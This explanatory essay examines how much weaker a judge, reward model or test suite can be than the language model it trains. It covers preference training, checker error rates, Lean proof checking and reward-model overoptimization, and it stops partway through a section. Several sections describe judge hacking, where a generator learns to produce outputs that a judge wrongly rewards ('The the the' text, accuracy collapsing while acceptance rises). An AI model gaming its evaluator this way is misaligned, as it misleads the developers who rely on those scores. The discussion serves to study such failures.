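# How Much Weaker Than the Model Can a Judge Be and Still Improve It?

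## Generators, judges and the gap between them

Developers train language models partly on judgments of the models' own outputs. In preference-based training, the model writes several answers to a request, a judge marks the better ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. The model being trained is called the generator (many papers say "policy"). The judge, or discriminator, scores the generator's outputs and can be a person, a program, a small network or another language model. The judge doesn't need to be able to write the answers it scores, and as models improve, fewer judges can. The question is how far behind the generator a judge can fall before its judgments stop improving the generator.

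A judge weaker than the generator can still improve it because picking a good answer can be easier than writing one. *RLHF is just barely RL* (Karpathy, 2024), a post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is preference-based training with human judges, gives the example of a poem about paperclips. Most people would struggle to write a good one, but they can pick the one that reads best from a few candidates. If training reinforces their picks, the generator moves toward the best of its own poems, which may already be better than anything the pickers could write. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, called this difference in ease the "generator-discriminator gap".

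That gap is the difference in difficulty between writing and choosing for the same person. A capability gap is the amount by which the generator is more capable than the judge. When training with a weak judge works, it works because choosing is easier than writing by enough to make up for the judge's lower capability.

Saunders and colleagues measured a similar gap in language models two years before Karpathy's post, under much the same name. Their 2022 paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared the average quality of a model's answers with the quality of the one a discriminator picks out of several. They called the difference the GD gap, for generator and discriminator. If the gap is negative, the discriminator is picking worse-than-average answers, and optimizing against it makes the generator worse.

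The terms "generator" and "discriminator" go back to generative adversarial networks (GANs). *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) described a contest like that between counterfeiters and police. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images of faces, and the discriminator, which acts as the judge, learns to tell those samples from real data. Against a discriminator of unlimited size, with unlimited data, the generator can win only by reproducing the real distribution. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora et al., 2017) proved that a finite discriminator with p parameters cannot tell the real distribution, to within an error ε, from one that contains only about p/ε² distinct examples (ignoring logarithmic factors). More training data does not help, because the limit is the discriminator's capacity.

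Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested how varied GAN output is by looking for near-duplicates in batches of generated faces. For two common designs, a batch of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that the generator could produce fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces. In what they call a crude first test, variety grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off. Each face could look convincing even when the set as a whole lacked variety, and the discriminator had no way to detect this. Most judges of language models are worse off than the discriminator in one respect, because they have no set of real good answers to compare against.

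### How preference-based training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback exists because people can recognise many qualities they cannot define. Gwern points out in *GPT 2 preference learning* that nobody can write a simple rule for good poetry or music, so the developer asks people instead. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (2023) traces the method from the work of Christiano and colleagues in 2017 to InstructGPT in 2022, for which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow written instructions.

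Training starts from a model that already gives passable answers, usually because developers have first fine-tuned it on answers that people wrote. For each of many prompts the model samples two or more answers, and the judge says which it prefers. People are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer that a long training run produces. Developers therefore use the collected comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that predicts a score r for any answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

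P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring output has a 73% probability, and with a two-point lead, 88%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 3 has meaning only relative to other scores, such as a 2, based on the same judges' choices.

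The developer then turns the reward model on fresh answers from the generator and reinforces those that score high. Without a brake, the generator would drift to whatever text the reward model happens to score highest, however strange. The usual brake is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from where they started, and training maximises

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

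where λ sets the strength of the brake. In the ideal case the solution is simple: each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/λ). Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by one point. With λ = 1 the better-scoring answer ends at 73%, and with λ = 0.25 at 98%. A weak brake amounts to a large bet on the reward model being right. The formula also shows where the content comes from. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, so the judge reweights what the generator can already produce and adds no text of its own. A judge who could never have written the winning answer can still raise its probability.

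Much recent work scores answers in groups. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the generator writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight, and the judge scores them all. Each answer's training signal is its score minus the group's average, and some versions also divide by the spread of scores within the group. If the judge accepts three of eight answers, scoring them 1 and the rest 0, the average is 0.375, so each accepted answer gets +0.625 and each rejected one −0.375. Training makes the accepted answers more likely and the others less so. Subtracting the average cancels the difficulty of the prompt, because a hard problem lowers all eight scores. If the judge accepts all eight answers or none, every signal is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt.

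### Measuring how well a judge judges

When answers are either right or wrong, three numbers describe a judge. The table shows eight invented answers to a mathematics problem and the score a judge gave each one. The judge accepts any answer that scores above 0.5.

| Answer | Truth | Judge's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.9 | accept |
| B | right | 0.8 | accept |
| C | wrong | 0.7 | accept |
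| D | right | 0.6 | accept |
| E | wrong | 0.4 | reject |
| F | right | 0.3 | reject |
| G | wrong | 0.2 | reject |
| H | wrong | 0.1 | reject |

The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here three of four, or 0.75. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here one of four, or 0.25. Both depend on the threshold. At 0.25 instead of 0.5, the judge would accept every right answer but also half the wrong ones. The AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. The right answer scores higher in thirteen of the table's sixteen such pairs, so the AUC is 0.81. A judge that scored at random would get 0.5.

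When the reward is a plain accept or reject, the average reward is the true-positive rate for a right answer and the false-positive rate for a wrong one. Training therefore favours right answers as long as the true-positive rate is higher, and even a poor judge meets that condition. But the condition applies to the generator's current outputs, and training changes those outputs. If the generator learns to write more answers like C, the judge's false-positive rate rises even though the judge has not changed.

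### Three ways in which a judge stops helping

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) give a formula for how much a judge contributes by choosing between two of the generator's answers to the same prompt. They measure the gain as how much better the chosen answer is, on average, than a single answer from the generator, and prove that it equals μ × ν. Here μ is the average difference in quality between two of the generator's answers, and ν is the judge's edge over chance in ranking them, with larger differences in quality counting for more.

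Suppose half of a generator's poems deserve 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other half deserve 0.8, for an average of 0.6. Two random poems differ by 0.4 half the time, so the average gap μ is 0.2. A judge who picks the better poem in 70% of those cases has an edge ν of 0.2 over chance. Keeping the poem the judge picks from each pair raises the average by 0.04, to 0.64. The judge's size and writing ability affect this gain only through ν, which measures how well the judge ranks this generator's current outputs.

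Motwani and colleagues also show that when the gain from choosing is positive, training improves the model in proportion to that gain, provided the update is small and follows the idealised KL-penalised form. They offer this as an account of the mechanism and do not claim that it guarantees improvement in practical training. The account is still useful because a judge can stop helping for different reasons.

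Sometimes the verdicts carry no information about the generator's current outputs. This happens when ν falls to zero because the judge can no longer tell better from worse, as when a beginner has to say which of two chess masters played better. It also happens when μ falls to zero because the generator's answers have all become equally good or identical. A badly set-up judge can cause the same problem early on. *CogEvol* (2026), a project that trains models to build educational web pages, found that its judge's scores clustered near the top of the scale when the instructions did not describe what an ordinary page or a good one looks like. New instructions lowered the average for scientific correctness to 3.54 out of 5, with only 3% of pages at the maximum, which left room to tell pages apart. Training on uninformative verdicts is mostly wasted effort, as the generator stalls or drifts without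 direction.

Judge hacking does more damage. The verdicts carry information at the start, but training keeps rewarding whatever the judge accepts, including its mistakes, until most of what the generator writes is text the judge wrongly accepts. In the formula, ν turns negative. Karpathy's example is an assistant that answers many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model scores that text highly. He adds that developers can add such cases to the reward model's training data, but new ones turn up, so they stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Overoptimization is the pattern in which a trusted measure of quality, the gold standard, rises and then falls while the judge's score keeps climbing.

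The initial rise does not always occur. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a generator of 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, with a language model of the same size as its only judge. The judge started with an AUC of 0.68, which is better than chance. After 150 steps, it accepted 99% of the generator's answers to held-out problems, up from 78%, but the share of correct answers had fallen from 61% to 43%. When the same generator was trained with the same recipe but rewarded for correct answers, its accuracy rose by about five points. The judge's errors therefore caused the decline, which shows that judge hacking can occur without a capability gap.

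A strong model can also fall short by copying a weaker model's errors. Suppose a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative and takes sarcasm at face value. A stronger model trained on those labels could recognise the sarcasm, but it may learn to call sarcastic reviews positive because that fits the labels better. It may well still end up better than its teacher, because the teacher's random slips do not form a pattern worth learning, but it stays below the ceiling it would have reached with correct labels. Researchers report the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the strong model closes as the performance gap recovered (PGR). Every score can rise throughout training, so an experimenter who looks only for collapse will miss this loss.

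### Whether judging is easier than producing

The case for weak judges rests on the claim that recognising a good answer takes less ability than finding one. A generator has to search a huge space of possible texts, while a judge only has to reach a verdict on one or two. Some mathematical problems show this difference clearly. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, as far as anyone knows, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Motwani and colleagues cite a further argument from learning theory, that a verifier can be a simpler function than a generator and so can be learned from fewer examples.

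*RLSR* (2025) suggests widening the asymmetry by giving the judge tools that the generator lacks. The judge could then run code to check a solution that the generator has to reach by reasoning alone. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, says in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that evaluating is already easier for a person than generating, and that an AI assistant makes it easier still.

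There is direct evidence of the advantage even where no program can check the answer. Motwani and colleagues had two language models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, write several stories from the same prompt and pick their own best by comparing them in pairs. A much stronger model, used as the gold standard, preferred the picked stories to ordinary ones, and did so more clearly when there were more stories to pick from. Each model judged its own stories, so there was no capability gap between writer and judge, and the result doesn't show how much weaker the judge could have been.

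The main objection is that judging, even if it is easier than generating, may not be easier by enough. In peer review, for example, a reviewer spends a few hours on a paper that took months to produce, mostly checking whether the methods look sound and the conclusions follow. It can take years to learn whether the finding is true or useful, and psychology's replication crisis showed that a whole field can build on results that do not hold. In a few hours, a reviewer can reject bad papers but can much less reliably tell a good paper from an excellent one. A judge has to make that second distinction to improve a generator that no longer writes bad papers.

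Older experiments with language models support the doubt. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human workers the same tasks in two forms, writing an answer and choosing the correct one from a list. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat the humans at writing and lost to them at choosing. In a summarization task, GPT-4 picked the correct summary every time when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. These models are several generations old, and the study compares models with people, so it does not prove that judging is harder than writing for any model. But the drop in accuracy on harder choices probably carries over to newer models. A judge's accuracy on easy choices is a poor guide to its accuracy on hard ones, and a generator that improves will produce more and more hard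 ones.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and generators with 0.6 to 8 billion. Making the judge larger kept helping even after it was larger than the generator. This counts against the hopeful view that judging is so much easier that a judge of equal size would already have all the capacity it needs. As the paper notes, though, the result does not mean that judging is intrinsically harder than generating.

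### Why the unit of the gap matters

Any statement about how weak a judge may be needs to specify a measure, because common measures give different answers. In one pair from Wang's experiments, the generator had 1.5 billion parameters and the judge, a model from a later family, had about 0.6 billion, so the generator was two and a half times as large. The two were nearly equal in accuracy, with the judge solving 58.5% of the test problems on its own and the generator 61%. Wang's own measure compares the judge's AUC, which reflects how well it sorts another model's solutions, with the generator's accuracy, after converting both to log-odds. By that measure, the judge was ahead.

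Parameter counts are easy to obtain but are the least informative measure, because newer or better-trained models do more with fewer parameters. Accuracy is more relevant, but it depends on the test and understates differences near the top of the scale, where going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors but adds only one point. Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses in head-to-head contests into points, have no such ceiling but apply only to the contest that produced them. In the work of Motwani and colleagues, the trained story-writing model led its untrained version by 181 Elo points on one benchmark, equivalent to winning 74% of comparisons. On another writing benchmark, which has a fixed maximum score, the same two models scored 80.9 and 77.0. The difference looks large in Elo points but modest in benchmark scores, and no general formula converts one into the other.

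## Mechanical checkers: test suites and proof checkers

A test suite is a list of inputs for a program, each with the output a correct program should return. A computer runs the generator's program on every input and compares the results with the expected outputs. The suite cannot write a program or explain why one failed, so its own accuracy at programming is zero, and it has no parameter count. Developers still use test suites to train models that program better than most people. The verdicts depend on the knowledge of whoever wrote the tests and worked out the expected outputs.

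A test suite is a weak judge, meaning that it could not do the generator's task. Weakness is different from unreliability, since even a capable judge is unreliable if it often gives wrong verdicts. Multiplying two proposed prime factors is a weak check that makes no errors, while a capable but tired professor misgrades some essays. Test suites are somewhat unreliable as well as weak. A suite with three inputs accepts any program that returns the right results on those three, even if it fails on others, and a strict suite can reject a correct program for printing its answer in an unexpected format.

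### How many errors training can absorb

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether a checker's errors only slow training down or can reverse it. The answer in their theory depends on a single number, which statisticians call Youden's index:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

A perfect checker has a J of 1 and a coin flip has a J of 0. A checker that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones has a negative J.

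One step of selection raises the share of right answers only if the checker accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose 30 of a generator's 100 answers are right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. It accepts 27 right answers and 42 wrong ones, so 39% of the accepted answers are right. A generator that learns to imitate them improves, even though most of them are wrong. If the checker instead accepts 95% of the wrong answers, it accepts about 66 of them along with the 27 right ones, and the share of right answers falls to 29%, below the original 30%. The break-even point is a false-positive rate of 90%, equal to the true-positive rate.

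A checker's small advantage compounds over repeated rounds. If the acceptance rates stay the same and the generator's answers in each round have the same mix of right and wrong as those accepted in the round before, the checker that accepts 60% of wrong answers raises the share of right answers to 49% after two rounds and 96% after ten. The checker that accepts 95% of wrong answers lowers the share to 20% after ten rounds.

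Rad and colleagues derive the same threshold for GRPO, in the version that divides by the spread of scores. The average rewards for right and wrong answers differ by J. Subtracting the group average leaves that difference unchanged, and dividing by the spread σ makes it J/σ. If p is the share of wrong answers that the generator gives to a prompt, then p changes over training time t as

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

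The learning rate η sets the size of each training step. The spread σ equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of answers the checker accepts. The spread is small when the checker accepts almost everything or almost nothing, so dividing by it magnifies the few verdicts that differ from the rest.

The last part of the equation is p(1 − p) squared. One factor is there because the generator learns by contrasting right and wrong answers, so it needs some of each. The other is there because an update of the same size changes a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1. With a perfect checker, the generator improves about 4.6 times as fast on a prompt it gets wrong half the time as on one it gets wrong 90% of the time.

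Every factor except J is positive, so J alone decides the direction:

- When J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer until almost none are left.
- When J is zero, there is no systematic change and the generator drifts by chance.
- When J is below zero, wrong answers spread until they have replaced the right ones.

Within the first regime, a checker's errors slow learning but do not change its final result, which is the distinction between rate and fate in the paper's title. A checker with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one to make the same progress.

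The theory allows two exceptions. A generator that never produces a right answer stays at p = 1 whatever the checker does, and a KL penalty stops p between its initial value and the extreme. The penalty can keep a misleading checker from completely ruining the generator, but it cannot make such a checker useful. Rad and colleagues also find that when several kinds of right answer exist, the one that was most common at the start displaces the others. The checker gives them all the same reward, so it does nothing to preserve the variety.

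### The threshold in an experiment

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems with test suites. They treated the suites' verdicts as correct and flipped some at random to produce a chosen J. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. They measured accuracy on 594 other problems, of which the model solved about 13% on the first attempt before this training.

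| J | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The sign of J predicted the direction of change, and even a checker that accepted 70% of wrong answers improved the model a little. The effect of noise on the final level is less clear, because the noisy settings were still well behind the clean one after 1,410 steps, and the researchers leave open whether those settings would ever have caught up.

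In the two settings with a J of 0.3, rejecting right answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones, and the spread σ may explain why. At the start, when about 87% of answers were wrong, σ was roughly 0.19 for the checker that accepted no wrong answers and 0.44 for the one that accepted 70% of them. A smaller σ means a larger push for the same J, so the push was more than twice as large in the stricter setting. This is a reason to prefer a checker that is too strict over one that is too lenient on hard tasks, where most attempts fail.

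The collapse at −0.1 is much steeper than expected for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer and longer answers. The training software cut off answers that exceeded the length limit and gave them no reward, whether right or wrong, which would have pushed the true J below the intended value.

This does not settle what J a real test suite has. Someone has to think of the inputs on which a wrong program would fail, and that gets harder as the problems get harder. Rad and colleagues warn that on very difficult problems, passing the tests may become almost unrelated to being correct. The suite does not need to be able to program, but the capability gap matters again if its author can no longer foresee how a capable generator's programs will go wrong.

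### Test suites with real holes

Random flips are also less harmful than the errors of actual test suites. If a suite misses a bug, it misses that bug every time, so the same wrong program earns a reward on every attempt. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how such errors affect training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the criteria for judging it before collecting the data.

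The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. MBPP+, a later project, added about 105 tests per task, which catch many wrong programs that the original tests accept. Zhang trained one copy of a model with the original tests as its checker and another with the extra tests. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks, the 400 training steps and the five random seeds. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both copies on 292 tasks that neither had trained on. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang repeated it with a DeepSeek model of 1.3 billion parameters and a Llama model of 1 billion.

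In the main experiment, the copy with the stricter checker scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap of less than 1.5 points would count as no meaningful harm, and the other two model families also stayed within that margin. Both Qwen copies improved on the original model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks, so the gap is not small merely because both runs failed.

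The generators also did not learn to exploit the gaps in the lenient tests. The share of rewarded answers that were wrong was 14.5% in the first quarter of Qwen's training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. It still did not grow in 800-step runs with DeepSeek and Llama, although the Llama runs were too noisy to rule out a rise of a few percentage points.

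Wrong rewards were very unevenly distributed across tasks. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and marked the tasks where some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During Qwen's training, 45.9% of the rewarded answers on the marked tasks were wrong, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The 18 worst of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of all wrongly rewarded answers. Developers can therefore use a quick check of this kind to find which tests to repair before training.

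Some of the apparent errors were correct programs that the extra tests, which are also imperfect, wrongly rejected. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 cases in the Qwen runs and classed about 48% as real bugs. Samples from the untrained models already contained most of the characteristic wrong outputs, so training with the lenient tests had selected existing mistakes rather than introduced new ones.

J is much less informative on the worst tasks, because it compares right answers with wrong ones, and a group of eight attempts at a hard task may contain no right answer. If the suite accepts two of the eight wrong programs, training reinforces those two. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was wrong. A checker can therefore have an adequate J over the whole training set and still steer training in a useless direction on particular tasks.

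The study's results match the theory's main prediction for a positive J, that wrong answers do not take over. They do not confirm that wrong answers die out, because the wrong answers' share of the rewarded answers fell in only one of the three families. The results also cover only small models, short exercises and short training runs. Zhang points to a 2026 experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false positives planted in arithmetic tasks made training stall in some cases and collapse in others. The damage depended on which wrong answers the checker accepted, and the overall error rate did not predict it.

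An exploratory part of Zhang's study tested the opposite kind of judge, one that is capable but unreliable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, far larger than any of the generators, read programs without running them and had to separate correct ones from wrong ones that had passed the original tests. Its AUC was 0.89 on programs by the small Qwen model but only 0.62 on programs it had written itself. The two sets of programs differed, so the drop cannot be attributed to self-judgment alone. The model often missed bugs that a hundred extra tests expose by running the code, even though it could have written those tests.

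### When training changes the wrong answers

The theory's main limitation is that it assumes fixed error rates when predicting the outcome of training, but the false-positive rate can rise as the generator's answers change.

Suppose a generator's answers are initially 30% right, 60% obviously wrong and 10% subtly wrong. The checker accepts 90% of the right answers, 5% of the obviously wrong ones and 95% of the subtly wrong ones. It may accept subtly wrong answers more often than right ones because some right answers have an unusual form, while the subtly wrong ones look exactly as expected. In each round, the generator learns to reproduce the mixture of answers the checker accepted.

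| Round | Right | Obviously wrong | Subtly wrong | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 68% | 8% | 24% | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 73% | under 1% | 27% | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 72% | under 1% | 28% | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 23 | 46% | under 1% | 54% | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The checker applies the same standards throughout. J starts at 0.72, from which the fixed-rate theory would predict steady progress to near-perfect accuracy. Two rounds later, the obvious errors are gone, the remaining errors are the kind the checker accepts, and J is negative. Accuracy peaks at 73% and then declines, while the share of answers the checker accepts keeps rising.

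If the checker accepted subtle errors and right answers equally often, their ratio would stay constant. An ordinary test suite comes close to this because it gives every passing program the same reward. That may be why the share of wrong answers among rewarded answers stayed flat in two of Zhang's three model families.

Rad and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave changing rates to later work. Their equation gives the direction of learning at any moment from the rates at that moment, but their experiments kept the rates constant. A developer who measures J once, before training, therefore knows only which direction learning will take at the start. The danger is greater when the judge is a language model, because fluent text can be wrong and still pass in many more ways. The judge in Wang's experiment, for example, came to accept 99% of answers.

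### Proof checkers

Some checkers for mathematics have practically no false positives. Lean is a programming language in which people and models write theorems and proofs as code. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. This check doesn't require understanding the proof's overall strategy or why someone would try it.

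Proving that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1 takes one inventive step, which is noticing that the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). Checking the proof takes only routine steps: multiplying out the brackets, confirming that a square is never negative and that x + 1 is not negative in this range, and concluding that their product is not negative either. A longer proof requires more such steps but no more insight from the checker. The kernel could never have found this factorization, but it can check a proof that no mathematician has found, so the gap in ability between prover and checker can be almost unlimited.

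The kernel might contain a bug, so other programmers write independent checkers. Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark for these checkers listed on the Lean project's news page, opened in 2026. Users must also check that a proof adds no axioms and does not contain the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a gap for now.

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several proofs of a formal statement and earns a reward for each one that Lean accepts. With a false-positive rate of zero, J equals the true-positive rate, so it is positive whenever Lean accepts any valid proofs. The generator cannot drift toward convincing but invalid proofs, because Lean rejects them. The remaining obstacle is a theorem on which every attempt fails (p = 1), so developers need hard statements that the generator can sometimes prove.

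OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early Lean prover that learned to solve high-school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. By 2026, OpenAI's models were writing proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. On 8 September that year, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17.

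On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger set of 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). According to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and "many of the proofs" have Lean versions. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to the repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

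The release shows what happens to a strong generator's output with and without a mechanical checker, though not how OpenAI trained the model. One day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated a central argument and the two papers that relied on it. It also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean routinely catches such errors, and would not have compiled a formal version of the faulty step.

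People judge the results that lack a Lean proof, and each subject has few such judges. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, looked through thirty manuscripts in his field, considered seven relevant and found only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, Infobae reports, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half of the results that Lean had not checked.

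### What a person still has to check

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean defines 1/0 as 0 because every operation in it must return a value. No number has a reciprocal of zero in ordinary mathematics, but if someone asks for one in Lean, the answer "zero" has a one-line proof.

During training, a badly translated statement acts like a hole in a test suite. The proof is valid, so the checker accepts it every time and the generator is rewarded for solving the wrong problem. Lean's false-positive rate, measured against what people wanted to know, is therefore above zero and depends on the quality of the translations. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, the page for Google DeepMind's public collection of formal problem statements, asks contributors to report and fix incorrect ones.

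Checking the statements takes much less work than checking the proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company's blog post about an earlier OpenAI release, a reader would need to compare twelve formal statements with the claims, while the argument runs to 249 pages. The reader also has to check the definitions that the statements use. Someone who understands the question can do this without being able to answer it, so here too a weaker judge can supervise a stronger generator.

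A valid Lean proof is also weak evidence that an accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of the true claim about x³ − x² − x + 1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors and returned a valid proof, so the successful check did not confirm the original text.

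Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. The Lean code also reached its bound by a different calculation. They conclude that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong. Hansen believes that the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI has said that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

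The difference matters to mathematicians because they read proofs for methods they can use elsewhere. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper was technically correct but had so far learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". Lean accepts correct proofs whether or not people can follow them, so a generator trained only on its verdicts would get no reward for writing clearly.

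## Small reward models training larger language models

Developers use reward models to judge qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a summary useful. A reward model can be much smaller than the generator it trains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurement of how much a generator can be optimized against a reward model before the generator gets worse. It used GPT-3-generation models, but researchers still build on its formulas.

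### A large model in place of people

Finding the point where training stops helping takes thousands of quality measurements, and paying people to make them all would be too expensive. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, treating its score as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and used them as the judges.

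The researchers then optimized a generator, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against one judge at a time and tracked both scores. They used reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty, and a simpler method called best-of-n, which requires no retraining. The generator writes n answers, and the judge picks the one it scores highest. A larger n makes it more likely that one of the answers will exploit a mistake in the judge's scoring.

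One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a judge of 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which the gold standard scored at 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The judge's score for its pick rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold standard wrongly scored higher than the sponge, at 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

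### The two formulas and the peak

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the generator by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. The gain in gold score, R, then followed one formula for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial benefit of following the judge, and β describes how quickly that benefit wears off. Both depend on the judge. The researchers chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

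The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). Its height there is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance.

The table compares two invented judges, both with an α of 0.6. The weaker one has a β of 0.15 and the better one 0.10. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of answers per prompt.

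| Distance d | Answers per prompt | Gain with the weaker judge | Gain with the better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 147 | **0.60** | 0.80 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.45 | **0.90** |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Reducing β by a third moves the peak from a distance of 2 to 3 and increases its height by half. At a distance of 1 the two judges look almost equally good, so a short trial would reveal little about how differently they behave later.

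For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. Because the ratio α/β is in an exponent, small improvements in the judge matter more. With an α of 0.5, reducing β from 0.15 to 0.125 moves the peak from a distance of about 10 to 20 and raises the gain there from 1.5 to 2.5. Distances for the two methods aren't comparable, since reinforcement learning moves the generator much further for the same improvement.

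### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the judge's scores cannot explain the peak. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Picking high-scoring answers then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, so each extra point of score brings, on average, half a point of true quality. The noise slows improvement but doesn't reverse it, much like errors in a test suite whose J stays positive. Gao and colleagues link this slowdown to α.

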